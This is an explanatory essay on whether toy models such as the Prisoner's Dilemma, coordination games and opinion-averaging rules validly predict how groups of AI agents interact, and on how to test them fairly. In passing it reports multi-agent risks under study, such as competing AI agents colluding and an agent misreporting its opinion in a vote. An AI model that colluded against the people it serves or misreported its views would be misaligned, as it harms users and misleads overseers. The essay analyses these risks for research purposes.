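# Toy models of interacting AI agents: whether they are valid and how to test them

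## What is a toy model of interacting AI agents?

A toy model is a deliberately simple model that keeps a few features of a system to show how they produce an outcome. The real system that the modeller wants to understand is called the target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives Schelling's model of segregation as a typical example. In it, households on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the grid can end up sharply divided even when every household would have been content on a mixed street. The model leaves out prices, landlords and laws to isolate the effect of the households' preferences. According to the encyclopedia, toy models usually predict poorly, and scientists seem to value them for other reasons.

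Researchers now apply such models to AI systems that interact with one another, often groups of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses actions. It often has a memory of earlier steps and tools such as a web browser. Two of these agents might negotiate a price on behalf of a buyer and a seller. Simpler programs also interact, such as the software that sets petrol prices at competing stations. In a toy model, "agent" means only whatever makes the choices, which may be just a row in a table.

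People already use these models to reason about risk, so it matters whether the models can be trusted. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by 44 researchers, classified failures in groups of AI agents by the kind of game the agents are in. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with partly different goals can fall into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Some of the survey's evidence comes from real events, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Much of the rest comes from simplified games, simulations and theorems about small learning programs, partly because large deployments of interacting agents were still rare in early 2025. Hammond and colleagues wrote that research on runaway feedback and instability had mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems, and they asked for studies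 of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. If the match is bad, a regulator who relies on the models may guard against a danger that never arises, or be reassured by good behaviour that does not last.

### Games

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and payoffs. A payoff is the number that the game assigns to a player for each combination of choices, and a higher number means an outcome that the player prefers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers whom a prosecutor tempts separately to confess, each player either cooperates or defects. Here is a version with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

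| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best response in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, it is Column's too. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

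Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who switches alone from defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium, because from mutual cooperation either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting, and a lone cooperator can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which from highest to lowest must be the lone defector's, mutual cooperation's, mutual defection's and the lone cooperator's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes clear that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, since defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does.

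In a repeated game, the same players play multiple rounds, and each can see what the other did before. A player can therefore punish defection and reward cooperation, and the outcome depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten nobody can retaliate later, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine can't change that, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists call this backward induction. It leaves each player with 10 points, when they would have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout. It also requires much stronger assumptions about the players than the single round did. Each must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and must go on believing this even after watching the other cooperate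 for several rounds.

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle on constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that the result was not evidence about how people play a single round, and that people could not be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. This may be the first dispute over whether a toy model of interaction had failed a test or the experimenters had tested the wrong model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in later experience, people behave much the same in long games whether or not they know the length, except in the last few rounds.

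When the players do not know which round is the last, backward induction has nowhere to start. Modellers usually assume that after every round the game goes on with some fixed probability *p*. Take two players who both cooperate until the other defects, and after that defect for ever. Each can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when

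3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 1/2.

With these payoffs, an even chance of meeting again is enough to sustain cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. When the chance is above one half, the theory allows both outcomes and many in between, so neither cooperation nor defection by itself would refute it.

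In a coordination game, the players want to match each other but must settle on how. If two drivers each get 1 for keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, then "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. Hammond and colleagues built a version with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the result shows that language models can get stuck in this way, but not how often agents in ordinary use hold opposite conventions.

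In some coordination games, all the players prefer the same equilibrium but may not reach it. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 regardless. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. If both do this, the result can look just like the Prisoner's Dilemma, since both players end up with a worse outcome than they could have had. But stag hunters will cooperate if each is confident that the other will, whereas in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma that confidence makes defection no less tempting.

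The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four agents get 10 tokens each, which they can keep or put in a common pot. The pot is then doubled and shared equally. Each agent ends with 20 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each contributed token returns only half a token to the agent that contributed it, so an agent does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do, even though each contributed token leaves the group one token better off. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

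### Groups and learners

Group models usually have no payoffs. Each agent holds an opinion, perhaps a number between 0 and 1, and an update rule sets its next opinion based on what it has just seen. Under the simplest rule, an agent takes the average of its own opinion and its neighbours', so an agent at 0.2 that sees 0.5 and 0.8 moves to 0.5. The modeller applies the rule to every agent repeatedly and watches whether the group agrees, splits or follows a few members. In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the average of the whole population, which makes the mathematics easier but ignores who is connected to whom. The simplest network is a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and found that the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per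 cent by the eighth rewrite. A toy model of that decline with a single parameter could assume that every rewrite destroys the same fraction of what is left, roughly 6 per cent. Fewer than 40 per cent of the answers would then be right after sixteen rewrites. This prediction would be wrong if, for example, the first few rewrites removed the fragile details and left sturdier ones. Hammond and colleagues describe the general difficulty with simulating AI networks as keeping the simulation close enough to the real world to predict it and simple enough to analyse.

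In learning models, agents start with no knowledge of the game and adjust by trial and error. A standard example is Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a score for each action, usually picks the action with the highest score, and occasionally tries another at random. After each payoff, the program moves the score of the action it took part of the way towards that payoff. For example, if the score for defecting is 2, the payoff is 5 and the step size is one tenth, the new score is 2.3. A single Q-learner in a stable setting will, under modest conditions, find the best course of action. Two or more with partly conflicting interests may cycle without settling, because each one's changes keep altering what the others are trying to learn. Chaotic behaviour can even become the norm as the number of learners grows, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it in the leading AI systems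 of early 2025. A language-model agent's internal parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it plays, and it adapts by reading the record of earlier rounds. Anyone who applies a result from Q-learners to language models is therefore assuming that the two kinds of adjustment have similar effects.

### Four things "valid" can mean

People who call a model valid may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

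They may mean that the model's assumptions are true of the agents. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents would have to be programs that understand the payoffs and care about nothing else. Hardly any toy model fully meets this standard, because every one contains idealisations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows are false but makes to simplify the model or isolate one cause. Some idealisations do more harm than others.

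They may mean that the model predicts outcomes, for instance how often two agents will cooperate, whatever goes on inside them.

A stronger claim is that the model identifies the right cause. A model can predict behavior correctly without doing this. For example, theorists have at least three explanations for why people cooperate until near the end in games of known length: players ignore small gains, they cannot compute the full argument, or each suspects that the other is not strictly rational. All three are compatible with the same pattern of play.

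Finally, they may mean that the result has external validity, that it holds outside the setting in which it was found. In their survey, Hammond and colleagues make a cautious claim of this sort based on GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of runs, from which Hammond and colleagues infer that such systems, without further protections, may repeat or speed up the ruin of common resources. They may well be right, but results from a simulated lake are far from showing how a company's agents would use a real one.

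A toy model can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its cause. Suppose two language-model agents play the repeated dilemma above with a 90 per cent chance of another round, and they cooperate throughout. The model predicts this result if each agent cooperates until the other defects, because each would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from a single defection. Cecilia Tilli offers another explanation in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She argues that current language models are not very strategic or goal-oriented, so their cooperation may come from incompetence at pursuing a goal, and observers who mistake it for safe behaviour may be falsely reassured. An experimenter can test the two explanations by cutting the chance of another round to 10 per cent. That is far below the threshold of one half, so agents that cooperated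 for fear of retaliation should now defect, while agents that cooperate out of habit will continue. If they continue, the model predicted the first result correctly but was wrong about what caused it. A regulator who relied on the model's explanation might require agents to keep lasting identities so that they expect to meet again, but this would have no effect on their cooperation.

In the driving experiment, by contrast, a coordination game explains why the two specially trained models got in each other's way, since they had learned incompatible conventions. Taken literally, though, the game predicts failure in all 40 scenes, and the models failed in 31.

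Some philosophers would object to scoring toy models in this way at all. *Probing Possibilities*, a paper that compares toy models with two related kinds, argues that toy models are useful for exploring what is possible, so their validity does not depend mainly on whether they fit any particular real system. On that view, the table of 3, 0, 5 and 1 is already useful because it proves that agents can each choose their best response and all end up worse off. It does not show how often real AI agents will do so, and finding that out requires watching them play.

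## How can a model with false assumptions still be informative?

The harm a toy model's false assumptions do depends partly on why the modeller made them. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three reasons, each of which commits the modeller to a different claim about the details left out.

### Three reasons for leaving things out

In Galilean idealisation, the modeller distorts a system because a faithful version would be too hard to calculate, and intends to put the detail back later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied the system with the least resistance he could find and assumed that it behaved in roughly the same way. Rohwer and Rice (2013) point out in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* that such a distortion is no longer justified once better mathematics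 or computers make it unnecessary. Someone who wants to know how a hundred purchasing agents will bid against one another might start with two to keep the model manageable, but still needs to show what happens with three, ten and fifty. If the predicted price fluctuates as the number grows, the two-agent model was not an approximation of the larger market.

Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the outcome, with no intention of adding the rest back later. A common derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the prediction, so a physicist who leaves them out is correctly claiming that they don't matter here. In the driving experiment, a modeller could treat the coordination game as minimalist and claim that incompatible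 conventions alone explain why the two language models blocked the ambulance. This would imply that nothing the game omits made a difference, including the wording of each scene and the randomness in the models' answers. But the pair sometimes cleared a path, so at least one of the omissions must have mattered.

In multiple-models idealisation, researchers use several models that contradict one another because no single model has every desirable property. A more precise model, for instance, usually covers fewer cases. The US National Weather Service forecasts from three models with conflicting assumptions because the combination predicts best. For a group of AI agents that discuss a question and then vote, a modeller could use an averaging rule to study how opinions spread and a game to study why an agent might misreport its opinion. These models can't both be true of the same agents, because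 agents have no goals in the averaging model but act only on their goals in the game. Each model may still be good enough for its own question.

Putting detail back into a model is harder than the Galilean picture suggests. *Deidealization* sorts the difficulties into recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating a model, and argues that the idea of simply reversing an idealisation is often misguided. For example, a modeller can't let the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma talk just by adding another number to the payoff table. The modeller has to decide which messages exist, how much sending them lowers the sender's payoff, and whether the listener believes them, and these choices create a different game. Luo and Chua (2026) agree that the standard account of de-idealisation has become unrealistic, but they defend a looser practice, drawn from examples in physics, in which scientists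 check an idealisation within one model, by comparison with another model, or by measurement.

### The usual idealisations in models of AI agents

Six assumptions are common in this field. Each removes one complication so that the modeller can see the effect of something else.

| Assumption | What it isolates | How real agents break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known payoffs | The effect of incentives, without doubt about what anyone wants | Users give agents goals in words, seldom a number for each outcome, and an agent has to guess the other side's goal |
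| Perfect rationality | Where the incentives lead, without mistakes | Language models misread rules, slip in arithmetic and may answer the same question differently on a second try |
| Identical agents | The effect of interaction, without differences in character or skill | Companies build agents on different models and give them different instructions |
| No memory | The temptation of the present round, without reputation or revenge | Agents read records of earlier rounds, though long records may lose details |
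| Random pairing | The effect of the population's make-up, without lasting relationships | Agents meet through particular platforms and can return to partners that treated them well |
| No language | The effect of the choices themselves, without promises or threats | Language-model agents deal with one another largely in text, and can bargain, persuade and deceive |

Even a badly false assumption is harmless if the result doesn't depend on it. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) acknowledges that the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma requires little of its players. They only need to rank the outcomes consistently, and they don't need to predict each other's choices because defection is better against either one. An agent that reasons poorly about others could still meet those conditions, whereas the backward induction in the ten-round game fails much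 more easily.

Random pairing, however, can decide the whole result. Suppose that half the agents in a large population always cooperate and half always defect, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator). If they meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 points a round and defectors 3. But if four meetings in five are between agents of the same kind, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors only 1.8. A model in which successful types spread would predict that defection takes over under random pairing and that cooperation grows, at least from this starting point, when like mostly meets like. A modeller who assumes random pairing for convenience has therefore decided which type spreads without checking which agents actually meet.

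### Credible worlds

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asked how economists learn anything from models that would not describe any real place however much detail was added. One of his examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Owners know the quality of their cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nobody buys at any price.

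Real people do buy used cars. Akerlof wanted his readers to accept a weaker and more general claim, that trade shrinks when sellers know more than buyers. Sugden argues that this claim can't be deduced from the model, because the proof covers only an imaginary market with two types of trader, evenly spread quality and other special conditions. To apply the result to real markets, readers have to reason by induction, the way someone might expect segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Philadelphia.

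Sugden argues that the leap is more reasonable when the model describes a credible world, one that could be real given what we know about causes. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as such people would. The assumptions also have to fit together. If an agent calculates perfectly in one part of a model and follows a crude rule of thumb in another, readers may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

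We can draw three kinds of inference from a model to the world. Suppose a cause produces a pattern in the model. If we have seen both in the world, we may infer that the cause produces the pattern there too (explanation). If we have seen only the cause, we may expect the pattern (prediction), and if we have seen only the pattern, we may suspect the cause (abduction). Work on artificial agents often starts from the pattern. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, a researcher recalls that the physicist Alex Hagel evolved small populations of neural networks that always became cooperative, but Hagel didn't know why. The two then looked for a very simple system that would do the same. Abduction is risky because several causes can produce the same pattern. For example, fear of retaliation and habit can both produce steady cooperation.

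Credibility is also a less reliable guide for AI agents than for people. Because we know families, we find it believable that they dislike being heavily outnumbered by neighbours of another group. Few people know language models as well, and the models' fluent, human-sounding text makes it easy to assume they have human motives. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* raises the question of whether credibility is reliable for toy models in general. It notes that the standard examples omit factors known to influence real markets and populations, and contain idealisations that modellers cannot remove by the usual methods.

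### Possible and actual explanations

What we can learn from a toy model depends partly on the theory behind it. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) calls a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it doesn't. For example, a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, which astronomers can use to calculate how much the omitted planets matter. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, embedded models show how a phenomenon actually comes about. Schelling's segregation model is autonomous, and the paper argues that some autonomous models are best read as showing only how a phenomenon could come about.

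One example is a model that the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000, in which agents without preferences or plans exchange money in encounters modelled on collisions between gas molecules. The model reproduces the general shape of the income distribution in many real economies. Other processes can produce the same curve, so the match, though striking, does not show that wages are set by anything like molecular collisions.

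Most models of AI agents are autonomous in this sense, because they are not based on a well-confirmed theory of how language models choose. A model of learning programs is a partial exception when it is applied to software that runs the same learning rule. The model is then correct about the agents by construction, but it may still be wrong about their surroundings.

Rohwer and Rice describe a successful model of mere possibility from biology. Animals that compete for food or mates often stop short of serious injury, and around 1970 biologists commonly explained this by saying that restraint helps the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 that selection acting on individuals could be enough. In the simple version of their Hawk-Dove game, hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves back down if the opponent attacks. The winner gains *V* and an injury costs *C*,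 which is larger. Two hawks average (*V* − *C*)/2 each, a hawk takes *V* from a dove and leaves it nothing, and two doves get *V*/2 each. When a share *h* of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well if

*h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V* = (1 − *h*)*V*/2, that is, if *h* = *V*/*C*.

In the hawk-dove game, with a prize of 4 and an injury of 10, the population settles at 40 per cent hawks, so most animals show restraint although none acts for the good of the species. The game assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction, random pairing and constant payoffs, and Rohwer and Rice argue that no real population goes through the process it describes. They think Weisberg's classification of idealisations needs a fourth category for such cases, hypothetical pattern idealisation. Removing the false assumptions would not help the modeller, who wanted to see whether individual selection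 *could* lead to restraint across many very different species.

Showing that the harm from injuries actually produced restraint in a given species takes other evidence. Northcott and Alexandrova adopt a standard view of causal explanation, on which to explain an outcome by a cause is to claim that intervening on the cause would have changed the outcome. A biologist would therefore have to find out whether the restraint disappears when injuries become less harmful. The algebra can't show this, but it suggests where to look, because the predicted share of hawks rises as *C*, the harm from an injury, falls.

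### Does the result survive a change of assumptions?

A modeller can at least find out which of the false assumptions a result depends on. The biologist Richard Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. This method is called robustness analysis, and Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen's chapter on it quotes Levins's line that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three versions of the method: changing the model's numbers (parameter robustness), its causal set-up (structural robustness) or the kind of mathematics that expresses it (representational robustness). Their example is a principle about predators and prey, which implies that a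 poison that kills both will increase the prey's share of the total. The principle held under all three kinds of change, including a switch from equations for whole populations to simulations of individual animals.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to check by hand. With the payoffs above, two agents that cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever are in equilibrium if the chance of another round, *p*, is at least one half. If the lone defector gets *T* instead of 5, the threshold becomes (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1), which is one third when *T* is 4 and three quarters when *T* is 9. The exact threshold therefore depends on the payoffs, but it stays below one however large *T* gets, so a high enough chance of meeting again can still sustain cooperation.

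Now suppose that an agent that means to cooperate has a 5 per cent chance of defecting by accident, and that the other agent cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate. An agent's extra points are those it earns beyond the 1 point a round that permanent defection would bring. While both mean to cooperate, each averages about 1.95 extra points a round, and both actually cooperate with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. Over the whole game, each can expect about 1.95/(1 − 0.90*p*) extra points. An agent that defects on purpose gains 3.8 extra points on average in that round and none later. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if *p* is about 0.54 or more, close to the threshold without mistakes.

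The agents' behaviour changes far more. The first accident ends cooperation for good, and with two agents it happens after about ten rounds on average. Only about 36 per cent of pairs that play ten rounds avoid an accident. The equilibrium still exists despite the mistakes, but this does not mean that such agents will normally keep cooperating. A more forgiving rule might do better, so the modeller needs to know how real agents respond to an apparent betrayal.

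The single-round result also depends on each agent caring only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that each agent values the other's payoff half as much as its own, as an agent trained to be considerate might. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each, lone defection 5, lone cooperation 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5. Defecting is still the best response to a cooperator, but cooperating is now the best response to a defector, so the game has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. If the weight on the other's payoff rises above two thirds, cooperation is best whatever the other does. In game theory, payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so this is a new game and the theorem about the old one still holds. But anyone applying the model still has to find out which game the agents are playing.

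Philosophers disagree about how much a robust result is worth. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober complained that robustness analysis tries to confirm a claim without evidence from the world, and works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that it produces a conditional statement: other things being equal, if the shared structure is present, the result will follow. Finding out whether a given system has that structure takes observation. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend economists' habit of replacing one set of unrealistic assumptions with another, arguing that theorists trying to capture a mechanism need to know that the result comes from it. Sugden also accepts the method, but notes that it only supports inferences from some models to other models. Agreement among models is also weak evidence when they all share a mistake. None of the three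 variants above allows the agents to talk, so we can't learn from them whether talking would matter.

### The case against the Prisoner's Dilemma

Northcott and Alexandrova accept that an idealised model can explain an event if its false assumptions make no difference to the matter at hand. But they argue that in the Prisoner's Dilemma these assumptions usually do make a difference, and that theorists have rarely checked. The academic database JSTOR listed almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960. Most of those they looked at developed the theory or reported laboratory experiments, and very few tried to explain a particular event outside the laboratory in any detail. They found biology not much better, quoting Clements and Stephens, who wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence of cooperation between unrelated animals in any situation where the payoffs were known to fit the game. In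 2002 Johnson and colleagues allowed one exception, a virus.

During the First World War, soldiers on the Western Front often kept informal truces with the enemy in the opposite trench, against their commanders' wishes. In the most famous application of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) explained these truces as cooperation in a repeated version of the game. He argued that the best strategy was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. Much of the history fits this explanation. Soldiers answered a breach with limited retaliation, and they showed that they could do harm by shooting accurately at harmless targets such as an empty barn. Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who began it. The truces collapsed when headquarters began to order frequent raids,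 which units could not fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties.

Northcott and Alexandrova went back to Axelrod's own main source, the historian John Ashworth, and found a much worse fit:

- Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and nothing in the game explains the other three quarters.
- Retaliation was typically about three times as strong as the breach, where tit-for-tat would match it.
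- Two sides playing tit-for-tat would never break a truce at all, yet breaches were common and soldiers had to develop ways to calm things down afterwards.
- Truces lasted partly because soldiers turned them into rituals and came to feel morally bound by them. Axelrod acknowledged this and suggested modelling it as a change in the payoffs, which might make it a different game.

Ashworth had better explanations for much of this. Truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Infantry and artillery also had different interests, so a two-player game can't represent what happened when enemy guns shelled the infantry. The infantrymen got their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press *their* gunners to stop.

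The soldiers already understood the logic of reciprocity, so nobody learned that from the game either. One of them wrote a story in which the British, under orders to raid, visit the German trench to ask for a volunteer prisoner, offering money and a stray dog in exchange. The Germans refuse, but give them a dead body to show to headquarters instead. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the Prisoner's Dilemma was worse than useless here, because it drew attention away from ritual, the breaches and the places where no truce arose. An article on the political-science site Good Authority argues that the soldiers were generally not in a Prisoner's Dilemma of any kind. For instance, if firing at the enemy mainly invites return fire, a soldier gains nothing by defecting even once, so the situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

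Northcott and Alexandrova acknowledge that a single case cannot settle the value of a whole literature. The truces' collapse under raiding is also decent evidence for a narrower claim, that truces depended on each side's ability to hold back and be seen to do so. But Northcott and Alexandrova can reply that Ashworth and the soldiers had already said this without game theory, and that most of the front had no truce even before the raids increased.

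Northcott and Alexandrova consider several other defences of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Supporters can point to laboratory experiments in which most people defect in single-round games once they have had time to learn. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that most experiments show how much depends on things outside the game, such as friendship, personality and the labels on the choices, and that laboratory results may not apply to banks or armies. Some economists treat payoffs as only a summary of choices, so that a model doesn't describe anyone's thoughts. This doesn't help if its predictions about behaviour are wrong. Others value the game as advice about what players should do, but the advice is good only for people who are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Northcott and Alexandrova concede most about the game's use as a source of ideas. They grant that it inspired better accounts of how entrepreneurs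 deal with venture capitalists, and that similar models have been credited with helping to design auctions for radio spectrum.

Rohwer and Rice reply differently, by distinguishing an explanation from a model that is merely *explanatory*. An explanation has to represent the relevant features of a real system accurately, while an explanatory model only has to justify true beliefs that help to answer a "why" question. On this view, the Prisoner's Dilemma could be explanatory about the trenches by showing that enemies can keep a truce out of self-interest, even if it explains no particular truce. Northcott and Alexandrova think such insight is valuable only if it leads to explanations. In *It's Just a Feeling*, they say more broadly that economic models do not explain.

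The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the value of a possibility proof depends on whether anyone doubted the possibility. Many biologists doubted that individual selection could produce restraint, so Hawk-Dove changed what they had reason to believe. No one in the trenches doubted that holding fire could be mutual, so proving it possible added little. A company might assume that a group of AI agents will behave well together because each has passed its own safety tests. The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show that this doesn't follow, since each agent can do the best thing for its own user and leave all the users worse off. But if the company's agents get stuck in a costly price war, calling it a Prisoner's Dilemma is only a guess about the cause. Anyone who makes that guess should be able to explain why other agents with the same incentives did not end up in one.

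## What counts as a fair test of a toy model?

In a fair test of a toy model, the modeller commits to a prediction that could turn out wrong, then checks whether a much cruder guess would have done just as well. If the modeller chooses a game after seeing a price war, that price war can't test the game. A modeller can nearly always find a game that would have produced a price war, and would have picked a different one if prices had stayed high.

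### Setting up the test

A simple experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates the steps. A language model repeatedly rewrote news articles and could answer fewer and fewer questions from the rewritten versions. In the toy model of this decline, every rewrite destroys the same fraction of the remaining information.

The modeller begins by stating which feature of the real system each quantity stands for. Here "what is left" stands for the share of correct answers. That differs from the share of facts still in the text, because a language model can guess some answers or remember the news from its training. This step needs more care when a model uses terms from another field. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation from the physics of magnets to groups of language-model agents that exchange messages about a question with two possible answers. An agent's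 position in the equation is the majority of the five votes it casts each round, and "temperature" is the amount of randomness in the fitted equation. Language models also have a setting called temperature, which El and colleagues say they did not vary.

The next step is to measure the parameters. The rewriting model has only one, the fraction that each rewrite destroys, and the modeller can estimate it from the first eight rewrites. If the modeller instead chose the fraction that gave the right final answer, that answer wouldn't count as a success. A stronger test is to measure the parameters on single agents and then predict what a group will do. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, did this with a surrogate, a low-compute rule fitted to an agent's answers and run in its place.

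The modeller then writes the prediction down before collecting new data. The rewriting model predicted that fewer than 40 per cent of the answers would be right after sixteen rewrites. One rival model, in which each rewrite removes a fixed 4.5 percentage points, predicts about 24 per cent. Another, in which the early rewrites removed everything fragile, predicts that the figure will stay near 60 per cent. All three models fit the results at the start and after the eighth rewrite about equally well, so the modeller can't use those two results to choose between them.

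Pre-registration means recording a prediction before the result is known, and it only works if outsiders can see that the prediction came first. Itkin fixed numerical predictions and the results that would refute them, but saved each prediction to a repository together with its outcome, so the record doesn't show which came first. Itkin acknowledges this and also reports two failed predictions, which a modeller revising the record afterwards would probably have left out.

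The test cases must be new as well. El and colleagues fitted their equation to half of their questions, then tested it on the other half and on unfamiliar kinds of communication network, such as regular grids. How far ahead the model has to predict also matters. For GPT-4o-mini agents answering new maths questions, their best rule scored 85 per cent when it predicted each round from the one before, but only 66 per cent when it predicted all eight rounds from the opening votes. Language models may already have seen a case that is new to the experimenter, if the game or its published results were in their training data (data leakage).

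Finally, the modeller compares the model with baselines, which are simpler predictors it must beat for its success to mean anything. For the rewriting model, an obvious baseline predicts that the text loses nothing more after the eighth rewrite. A good baseline leaves out exactly what the modeller claims is important. El and colleagues claim that agents respond to the messages they receive and to who sent them. One of their baselines therefore ignores the messages and predicts from the agent's assigned character and the question alone, so beating it suggests that interaction matters. Another is a mean-field model, which uses only the group's average opinion, so beating it suggests that it matters who is connected to whom.

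### Completeness

An error rate is hard to interpret by itself. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of 55 per cent accuracy, which would be striking for someone predicting a stock's movement from its past returns but extremely weak for an astronomer predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose to measure how much of the achievable improvement over a naive guess a model attains:

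completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

In a hypothetical example, a language-model agent plays three versions of the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a hundred times each. The versions differ only in how tempting it is to defect. A toy model predicts that the agent will cooperate in version A and defect in B and C.

| Version | Runs with cooperation | Runs with defection | Toy model predicts | Toy model's errors | Fewest possible errors |
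|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | cooperation | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 40 | defection | 60 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 80 | defection | 20 | 20 |
| All | 170 | 130 | | 90 | 70 |

The toy model is wrong in 90 of 300 runs, or 30 per cent, and a coin flip would be wrong in 50 per cent. The best predictor based only on the version would pick the more common choice for that version each time and be wrong in 70 runs, or 23.3 per cent. The toy model's completeness is (50 − 30)/(50 − 23.3), or 75 per cent. Game theory's standard prediction, that the agent always defects, would be wrong in 170 runs, or 56.7 per cent. Its completeness is −25 per cent, which means it does worse than a coin flip.

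The completeness score depends on the naive guess used as the baseline. If that guess is "always cooperates", which is wrong in 130 runs, the same toy model is only 67 per cent complete. A modeller can raise the figure by choosing a worse baseline.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to people's first choices in games with three options per player. They tested a cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that players differ in how many steps they reason about what others will do. It is based on level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, and so on. The model's completeness was almost the same in two sets of games, at 68 and 67 per cent, although it was wrong about 49 per cent of choices in the first set and 44 per cent in the second. The best achievable error was also lower in the second set, at 34 per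 cent compared with 41 per cent in the first.

In a third set of games, where the level-1 choice was much better than the alternatives against a random opponent, the model was 97 per cent complete. Someone who tested it only on games like these could truthfully call it nearly perfect, so a fair test also needs a defensible choice of cases. El and colleagues also selected their cases, keeping only the questions on which their agents' answers varied most, because otherwise there would have been little change to study. Their results may not apply to questions on which the agents start out sure.

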